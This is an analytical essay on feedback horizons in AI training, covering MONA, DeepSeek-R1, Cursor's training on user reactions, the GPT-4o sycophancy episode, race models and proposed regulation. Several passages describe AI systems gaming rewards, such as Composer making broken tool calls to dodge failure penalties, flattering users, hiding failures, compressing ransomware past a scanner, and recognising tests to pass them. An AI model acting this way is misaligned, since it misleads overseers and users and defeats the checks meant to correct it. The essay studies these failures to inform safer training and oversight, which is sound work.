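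All the experiments on splitting and chaining described above belong in the left-hand column. MAKER's moves, the running totals, the mathematics chains and the team tasks all had answers the researchers could check immediately. METR's 27 hours is the time the work would take a human, and a model may finish much faster. None of these results shows that short steps can replace feedback that takes a year to arrive.

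Splitting a task into smaller pieces doesn't make a late result arrive sooner. A company can divide the thinking behind a price into smaller questions and look up some of the answers today, such as what competitors charge. But at least one question will be a forecast, like whether customers will stay if a rival cuts its price next spring. Asking ten copies of the same model to make the forecast removes some random error, but all ten may share the same wrong idea about customers. If a plan depends on ten independent forecasts, each with a 90% chance of being right, there is only about a 35% chance that all of them are right, and the company can't find the wrong ones by checking today.

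Sometimes people understand how today's work leads to the later result well enough to check each part, as engineers do with a bridge design. Part of a software restructuring can be checked this way. An agent might make 500 small changes and run tests after each one to confirm that the product still behaves as before. Short steps, repeated attempts and good tests should make the agent very reliable at that part of the job.

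The restructuring is worthwhile only if customers later ask for features that the new design makes easier to build. No test of the 500 changes can show whether they will, so the engineer has to judge that in advance. If she is wrong, the restructuring will have been a mistake even if the agent made every change correctly.

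## What AI developers train on now

Training chatbots on people's preferences is common and already has a short feedback horizon. The developer usually scores each reply separately and doesn't pass the score back to earlier replies. Lindner told Filan that this is "kind of MONA already". The score is also a form of approval feedback.

Lindner contrasted two ways of training an agent on a task such as research. The developer could let it work for a day and score the final result, or stop it after an hour and ask whether its approach is good. Since 2024, when OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, developers have mostly moved toward scoring the final result.

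### From one reply to a whole session

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, and later up to 65,536. A program compared its answer with the known solution or, for coding problems, ran its code on test cases. The only other reward was for using the required format.

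The training algorithm made 16 attempts at each question and gave each attempt a weight that depended on its reward r:

A = (r − average reward of the 16 attempts) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so a correct answer reinforces the first line of reasoning as well as the last. The horizon is therefore tens of thousands of tokens long, though the score is available as soon as the model finishes.

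R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative methods, although DeepSeek never rewarded those habits directly. If DeepSeek had scored each line separately and rewarded it only for that score, someone would have had to recognise in advance that a line like "wait, let me check that" was worth rewarding.

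Coding agents work in sessions rather than single replies. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model on sessions that could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even a session that long doesn't take much time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task on a set of coding tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 17.7. If training sessions take about as long, a reward can cover hundreds of actions and still arrive within half an hour.

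### What happened to step-by-step feedback

In 2023, feedback on individual steps looked like a safety method that would also improve performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two scoring models, one trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution and one trained to judge only the final answer. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one each model scored highest. The model that judged steps selected correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also worked better.

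That experiment tested how well the two scoring models could choose among finished solutions. It didn't test what happens when a model that writes solutions trains on the step scores, so it provides little evidence about how much a short feedback horizon reduces capability. OpenAI also didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

DeepSeek tried step-level scoring models in reinforcement learning and set them aside for three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer will exploit the scorer's mistakes, so the scorer must be retrained, which complicates the whole process. DeepSeek found these scorers useful for ranking finished answers, as OpenAI did, but not worth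 the extra computation during training.

The first two reasons would also make MONA harder to use, since its overseer has to divide the work into steps and judge each one. The third applies to all learned judges, including those that score only whole answers. When DeepSeek trained the final R1 model to be more helpful, it used a learned preference score for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. So DeepSeek wasn't objecting to short horizons in particular, and it added that its failures didn't prove the methods couldn't work.

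Developers have since brought back some step-level feedback, but usually without a short horizon. Lindner said that "process supervision" used to sometimes mean what MONA does. By 2025, people using the term for reasoning models typically meant that each step gets a reward and training maximises the sum, so later rewards still affect how earlier steps are trained.

Cursor trains Composer 2.5 with both kinds of feedback. i-SCOOP describes Cursor's example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist. In a session with hundreds of good actions, one bad call may hardly change the final reward. So Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and trains the model to do without the hint what it would have done with it. This correction applies to a single turn, so this part of the training has a very short horizon. Cursor also keeps the reward for the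 whole session, which can still reinforce an early action because of what happened later.

Developers have also started to reward work that no test can check. Paper Instruments, a small company, trained an open model on tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, such as writing a memo on a possible acquisition or a chronology for a lawsuit (*Ultramarine 1 Flash*, 2026). It designed a separate reward for each task. The model improved by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. On the company's own test, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5.

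This is some evidence that a developer can compete by training on judgment. The tasks are synthetic, so the score can't depend on whether a real acquisition succeeds. But judging a finished memo doesn't shorten the horizon within the session if the score also counts toward every earlier search and note.

Lindner suggested studying multi-step reward hacking in the reasoning of current models. A model might write strange text in its reasoning because it helps the model get the right answer. If the developer then adds a reward for reasoning that looks good, the strange text may disappear while the model carries the same information in a hidden form. That would resemble the loan experiment, in which an agent with ordinary training passed along an applicant's nationality without mentioning it.

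### Rewards from real users

Some developers train models on the reactions of paying customers. Cursor trained Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

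In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor later did something similar with Composer. The company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it again, all in about five hours. In most interactions, the user responds to a suggested edit within an hour. Because the cycle is short, the training data comes mostly from the current version of the model, but the signal is still noisy and requires large batches.

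Cursor's model, Composer, learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally threw away any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

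Christiano predicted that repairs like these would lengthen the feedback horizon, as developers trained on misconduct they had discovered later. Neither repair lengthened it, because in both cases Cursor replaced a flawed quick measurement with a better quick one. But these flaws were easy to notice, since a falling number of edits shows up on a chart. Christiano's argument is mainly about tampering that stays hidden for weeks, and Cursor's examples don't show how a company would repair that.

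Cursor expects its feedback horizon to grow because, as agents take on longer tasks in the background, users may come back only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit. They were already adapting the training process to this change.

Jackson and colleagues also measured how often the agent's edits survived in the customer's code. In a test on live users, edits from the improved model survived 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Survival is closer than acceptance to what a customer cares about, but the paper presents it as a way to compare versions, not as a reward. If Cursor used survival to decide which versions to keep, it would be selecting models on later results, as in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues.

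### The market for longer tasks

Most agents train in artificial settings that companies build for the purpose. An environment might be a copy of a software project, a spreadsheet program or a shopping site. Each task comes with an instruction and a grader, which may be a set of tests or a language model that follows a written scoring guide. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs about what these cost:

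| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a lab | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other labs. A lab might spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a cheap task with a bad grader can waste more on computing than it saves on the purchase price.

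SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies in this market and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor now sell environments too, and the labs build many themselves. Bespoke Labs, which makes environments, has backers that include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Estimates of total spending vary widely. According to a 2025 press report, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Wing VC, an investor in Bespoke Labs, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected that to grow rapidly.

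Barber and Denain's interviewees said interest in longer tasks was growing. They had in mind an agent completing a whole piece of office work across several programs and then submitting the result. Such a task can take a day or less.

Developers need training tasks that their models can sometimes complete, which limits how long the tasks can be. If every attempt at a task fails, the results don't show which attempts were better, so buyers want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 tries. When it succeeds about 70% of the time, they may drop the task for harder ones. The tasks can therefore get longer only as fast as the models improve. This resembles the commenter's prediction about horizon h, in which every company trains at the longest horizon that currently works.

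The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking. For example, a coding agent may find the correct fix in a later version of the project that the environment's maker forgot to remove. One researcher also pointed out that well-designed and badly designed code can pass the same tests, a problem that *SWE-CI* examines.

A few new companies sell environments in which results take longer to appear. E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* advertises trading tasks in which a decision plays out over 96 hours and the reward is delayed. The company builds the tasks from real market data, so the agent may not have to wait four days for its score.

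TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes another startup, whose training environments stream data from wind farms, refineries or bioreactors to an agent as it works. The startup compares the agent's actions with what happened rather than with an expert's answer. Training on these environments raised one open model's success rate on new tasks from 25.6% to 39.5%. Some environments draw on months of operating records, but a reward can cover a few minutes of that period or all of it.

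None of these companies describes training a language-model agent on outcomes that took weeks or months to arrive, such as customer retention (whether people keep using a product). Some may do so without publishing it, since labs have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private. Spotify's podcast recommender, which learns from 60 days of listening, comes closest, but it chooses from a list rather than carrying out a series of actions.

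### How quick feedback made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the likely cause of the flattery. The company had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked useful separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery down.

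OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the testers' impression. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. This looks like the start of the pattern Christiano predicted, since the company's first response was to look at later results.

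In a longer account later that week, OpenAI instead listed better tests, more attention to expert testers, an optional trial period for users, and a commitment to block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. None of these measures would use later results to score earlier replies during training. OpenAI didn't explain in either post how long "long-term" would be or how it would credit a user's satisfaction to particular replies.

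The episode is weak evidence for lengthening horizons. It shows that a developer may want later measurements after quick ones fail, but most of the fixes OpenAI described were ways to judge the model better before release. Better judgment might have been enough, since the testers had noticed something wrong without waiting weeks for data.

MONA would not have prevented the flattery either. Farquhar and colleagues count it as single-step reward hacking, because a flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately. Training on longer-run satisfaction might discourage flattery that people come to regret. But it would also give a chatbot that talks to someone for months an incentive to influence what that person will like later, and such influence is harder to notice than flattery.

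### Why developers patch failures instead

Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised developers against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought those agents were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify losing good strategies that people don't understand. They called the usual approach "patching", in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. They recommended more monitoring before switching to MONA.

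They expected patching to stop working once agents could do things that nobody detects. In their example, a company trains an agent to make money with a computer, and the agent starts emailing people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. A basic scanner catches the malicious code. If the company penalizes the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward unless it looked useful to the overseer.

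They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all. Based on their results, they also warned against combining a monitor's penalty with full-length training unless the developer can accept hidden reasoning. They based their general advice on how weak agents were at the time, so it is less applicable now that agents can complete tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

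In an online discussion of the paper, a sceptical commenter asked why a lab would accept worse performance from MONA to prevent problems it couldn't see. He thought the AI systems that labs would use to speed up safety research probably wouldn't engage in invisible long-term reward hacking. He would rather see labs accept a similar loss of performance for other protections, such as using weaker models where possible. He would change his advice if MONA reduced performance very little and there was decent evidence that it prevented hidden hacks with catastrophic consequences.

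One of MONA's designers replied that a lab could benefit from the method without ever seeing the hacks. Suppose ordinary training produces a coding agent that leaves out error checks to make the program run faster. Its code causes failures months later, and the company concludes that nobody can anticipate everything. An agent trained with MONA might never learn to skip the checks. If the company compared the two agents, it would find far fewer bugs involving the second one's code, even if it never worked out why.

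The commenter found this plausible and described how a company could miss the opportunity by fixing each failure as it came up, without noticing that many had the same cause in training. No single failure would justify switching methods. A realistic experiment could change that by showing that MONA prevents many failures at once with little loss of performance. Companies might then adopt MONA to improve their products, even if they weren't convinced that it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

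The maintenance agent would suit such an experiment. A company could train one copy on a score for the whole session and another on an engineer's approval of each change, then count the bugs that customers report in each copy's code over the following year. It could keep those reports out of both copies' training and use them only to decide whether the method is worth its cost.

The designer agreed that the expense of trying MONA might be enough to stop companies, but he thought lack of practice mattered more. A developer that first tries MONA after problems appear will probably do it badly, because it won't yet know how to give useful approval. It would then compare a poor version of MONA with ordinary training it has spent years improving, and conclude that short horizons reduce capability too much.

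The commenter also suggested that labs could reveal enough about their training for outsiders to notice when long horizons might be causing failures. The designer doubted that labs would do this. He thought outsiders would need far more detail than labs now publish, and that sharing it with more than a very small group would conflict with security and with the labs' wish to keep their methods from competitors.

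## Whether a limit could hold under competition

Imagine two companies, A and B, that sell rival maintenance agents and train them on short feedback horizons. Either company can switch to a long horizon, which adds g to its own profit. Each switch also brings an expected loss of h to both companies, because a disaster caused by one company's agent could drive away the other's customers too, or do much worse damage. Suppose g is $10 million a quarter and h is $6 million. Compared with both staying short, the companies earn (in millions):

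| | B stays short | B goes long |
|---|---|---|
| A stays short | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B 4 |
| A goes long | A 4, B −6 | A −2, B −2 |

A earns 4 more by switching, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both switch, and each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had switched.

This happens only for some values of g. If g is 4, a company that switches loses 2 whatever its rival does, so the limit holds without any rule. If g is 15, both switch and each gains 3, so neither company wants a limit, though people outside the industry might. In general, a company switches when g is greater than h, and both regret it when g is also less than 2h. With n companies the upper bound becomes nh, so adding companies widens the range of g that leads to a race none of them wants. Where late results are too slow and noisy to be worth collecting, g is negative and short horizons last without a rule.

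Some of g may come from customers taken from the other company. If those customers account for 6 of the 10, those gains cancel out when both companies switch, and each ends up 8 worse off instead of 2. Each would still gain 4 by switching, so each has as much reason to switch as before.

Both companies will keep training on short horizons if something reduces the gain from switching by more than 4. Liability might do this. If each switch also costs outsiders an expected 20, making the company pay more than a fifth of that would be enough. But a court would have to trace a failure to a training decision made long before, and a company can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest insurance premiums that depend on an agent's "agency", such as how independently it works and how persistently it pursues goals. The company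 would then pay before anything went wrong. Customers could also remove the gain from switching by paying over 4 more for agents trained on short horizons, if they could identify them.

A shared rule works if the fine times the chance of getting caught exceeds 4. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 40, which is four times the extra profit from a long horizon.

### What models of races add

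Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose any level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

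s = µ / (en)

where n is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half of the time. Five teams choose 0.2 and cause one 80% of the time. But if µ is 2, skill matters so much more than cutting corners that two teams choose full safety. This matches the two-company example, where a small g left the limit stable.

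In this model, the risk is higher when teams know more about their rivals. With two teams, and µ and e again at 1, it rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Only racing is stable if this risk is low, and only restraint is stable if it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

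The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to what they see. In the two-company example, whether a limit holds depends on how quickly a switch is discovered. Suppose both companies keep short horizons until one discovers that the other has switched, after which both use long horizons permanently. A secret switcher gains 4 a quarter until the discovery and loses 2 a quarter afterwards. If each company values next quarter's profit at 90% of this quarter's, cheating is unprofitable when discovery takes three quarters but profitable when it takes four. If Ought is right that training on outcomes is hard to reverse, a single lapse could end the arrangement permanently.

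Inspectors might therefore do best to report quickly on how companies train their agents while revealing little about how capable the agents are.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that a promise by one company achieves much less than a common rule. His model concerns the share of computing power that labs spend on making AI more capable, not feedback horizons, and its numbers describe a scenario rather than a forecast. In that scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly.

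Gan also estimates how much of the extra risk comes from the contest for commercial leadership and how much from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal, or 44% in a scenario where full speed carries a 25% risk. A rule that stops companies from taking each other's customers could therefore matter about as much as one that makes them pay for shared harm.

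The company that is behind will probably abandon a limit first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and that they responded to their opponent's previous choice. In a game of this type described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice costs money and moves a company forward by 1, while an unsafe one moves it forward by 1.5 and adds to the risk of a setback, which can strike only the winner. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the setback also falls only on a player who took risks. If a disaster would also hurt a company's rivals, the company ignores their share of the loss, so restraint may be harder in practice than in these games.

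### Choosing the number

Any rule limiting feedback horizons needs a definition of "short". Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm, while Lindner would use the longest step that is still safe. Both describe the same boundary, but a company under competitive pressure has a reason to set it at the longest step it can.

Lindner told Filan that he expected developers to find a range of step lengths that arguments about how an agent might evade oversight show to be safe, and perhaps a range of longer steps that only tests suggest are safe. Most of the harm from competition will probably come in the second range, because the company that trusts its tests most can use the longest steps.

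Whether a limit holds also depends on the unit it is measured in. A one-hour limit gets looser as agents speed up, because an agent that works ten times faster can do ten times as much before anyone checks. A developer can loosen a one-step limit by redefining a step. Farquhar and colleagues note that most settings have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, but a company can bundle a hundred requests into a single tool call.

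As agents improve, the amount of work they can safely do between checks may shrink, even as they take on longer tasks. Suppose overseers can safely judge eight hours' worth of skilled work at a time. A 27-hour task, the longest that METR reported in November 2026, must then be split into four steps. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, a year later agents will manage tasks of about 270 hours, which need 34 steps. If steps had to shrink to two hours' worth of work because more capable agents could do serious harm in longer ones, the same task would need about 135 steps. Farquhar and colleagues accept that for strongly superhuman agents, a short enough step may be "a strong constraint with uncertain size".

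So g will probably rise, because each check costs money and rules out plans that an overseer can't follow. But h should rise too, since a more capable agent can do more damage, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a high enough risk makes restraint stable. Whether the limit lasts depends partly on which grows faster. It also depends on what companies believe, because they respond only to losses they expect. A long horizon encourages hacks that nobody notices, which makes h look small.

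### The proposal to ban long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed a stricter approach. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn of catastrophic risks. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. A summary from CHAI, lead author Michael Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, says developers should not be allowed to build "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind (*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, 2024).

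Their main reason is that nobody can safely test such an agent. To learn whether it would escape human control, a tester has to give it a real chance to escape or trick it into thinking it has one. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that tricks might work for years and lead to hundreds of reassuring papers, until an agent recognised the test and behaved well to pass it.

The proposal includes mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build these agents. Cohen told the interviewer that the law would also need a way to estimate which agents are capable enough to be dangerous. He suggested a list of dangerous capabilities and a threshold for training computation, though he called the threshold crude. Systems below the threshold and systems that purely imitate people would be exempt. Governments could deal with developers abroad by restricting their access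 to hardware or signing treaties and verifying compliance. He would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

Cohen has also designed an agent with a strict horizon. It works in a sealed room with one person, and each training episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its actions would affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen acknowledges that this agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. A maintenance agent that has to fix live products couldn't work this way.

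A ban on long-term planning differs from a limit on the feedback horizon because it could also cover agents trained with short horizons. An agent trained with MONA may plan a whole year's work because its overseer approves of good long-range plans, even though training never passed a later reward back to an earlier step. Legislators would have to decide whether to regulate how the agent plans or how the company trains it, and what length of time counts as long-term.

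One critic argued in the blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) that the proposal misunderstands reinforcement learning. Rewards make some responses more likely, but the agent need not value reward or try to get more of it. This is a fair objection to the prediction that an advanced agent would seize control of its rewards, but it matters less for a horizon limit. In the alerting example, training would strengthen the habit of hiding failures even if the agent did not value reward.

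The interviewer worried that a ban would also cover useful, harmless systems. Cohen agreed that it would, and doubted that anyone could draw a tight boundary before the rules were needed. A threshold based on computation is also a poor way to limit horizons, because a developer can lengthen the horizon in a late stage of training that uses little of the total computation. The position paper *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take on their own. This criterion is closer to what makes oversight hard, but it again concerns what an agent does in use rather than how it learned.

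No legislature appears to have adopted the ban. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and Cohen said it wasn't really about losing control of AI. METR asked the US government to develop standards for measuring "long-horizon autonomy" and to prepare to require reports on training runs. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the labs develop AI. Its audits could perhaps check a horizon limit, but the companies would first have to agree on one.

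### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector needs the training records to determine an agent's feedback horizon. Testing the finished agent isn't enough, because a model can do long tasks without having trained on late results. For every action used in training, the inspector would compare when the agent took it with when the latest information that affected its reward arrived. The longest gap is the horizon, measured in time.

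To check the horizon in steps, an inspector could change the rewards at the end of some recorded sessions and rerun the company's training code on them. If the credit for actions outside the permitted window changes, the company is breaking the limit.

A company could pass both checks and still train on late results. Suppose a scoring model rates each of the maintenance agent's changes the same day. In January the agent hides some failures, in March the products look unusually reliable, and in April the company retrains the scoring model on the first quarter's results. The January rewards never change, but from April onward the model scores changes like the ones that hid failures higher, and the agent learns to make more of them, even though the declared horizon is still one day. Any surrogate measure that the company keeps refitting can have this effect, and so can keeping whichever version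 of the agent had the best quarter.

The inspector therefore also needs the training history of every model that supplies scores, the company's reasons for choosing one version over another, and a record of which customer data went back into training. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. She would need automatic logs that the company can't alter afterwards.

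The hardest question is how much an overseer may learn from results. An engineer who has read last year's outage reports will score this year's changes differently, just as the retrained scoring model does. Banning all such learning would stop overseers from improving, but allowing all of it would permit the retraining loop. A possible compromise is to let late results influence new scores only after a person has worked out what caused them. The engineer could then learn that a certain kind of change causes outages, but the company couldn't feed the scoring model a quarter's raw totals. An inspector could check this by reading the explanations, though a hack that fooled the person who wrote them would still get through.

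Some laboratories now have outside evaluators working inside them, who are better placed to do all this than visiting auditors. They can question engineers and follow a training run as it happens, and they could tell rivals that a limit is in force without revealing the company's methods. But they would need access to the training systems as well as the models, and the freedom to report a violation. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with help from auditors approved by regulators. Even without penalties, evaluators can help by discovering a switch quickly. In the two-company example, the limit holds if they discover it within three quarters and the other company cares enough about future profits.

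Boddy and Joseph propose measuring the agent itself, by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Such a test might reveal long-term aims from earlier training, which no check of the reward code would find. But they haven't yet shown that it works, and persistence isn't the same as a long horizon, since a maintenance agent that spends all afternoon trying to fix a bug is also persistent.

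### Limits for some uses only

A narrower rule would apply only where failures do the most harm. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggests barring systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Boddy and Joseph would set different limits for different sectors and a hard ceiling for everyone.

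A limit that covers one sector, such as hospitals, is easier to sustain because every supplier faces the same rule. No supplier can win hospital contracts by switching to a long horizon, and hospitals can refuse to buy from a developer that won't show its training records. Developers could still train on results that arrive late in other markets, such as podcast recommendations, so they have less reason to fight the rule.

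A rule limiting feedback horizons for hospital agents works only if it covers an agent's whole training history. Developers usually sell one general model for many purposes, and a few weeks of short-horizon training on hospital work won't remove what the model learned from year-long results elsewhere. So the hospital market would have to be large enough to pay for a separate model. The rule also has to bind both the general developer and the firms that adapt its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer followed by specialist firms and warns that a weak minimum standard can do more harm than good.

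A partial limit also works only if the danger stays within the sectors it covers. In Farquhar and colleagues' ransomware example, the agent's job was to make money with a computer, which isn't usually classed as a high-stakes use. The agents that AI companies use for their own research aren't usually classed that way either, although a hidden failure there could affect every later model.

A universal limit covers these cases, but it requires much more. It has to bind every developer that could build a dangerous agent, including those abroad, and its penalties have to outweigh the gain in the market where long horizons are most profitable, not just the average gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country gets 1 for winning the race safely and 1 − W for losing safely. When W is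 small, a country gains little by racing and may prefer to stay safe. But W is large if each country expects the winner to dominate the others, and a treaty would then need much stronger verification and penalties.

Partial limits should hold best where mistakes are dangerous but results arrive quickly, as in much of the work of running a power grid. Developers lose little there by using a short horizon. Limits would be much harder to maintain in drug development, because a mistake can kill patients and the results that matter most take years. A company with enough old trial data could profit greatly from training on those results, and patients might benefit too.
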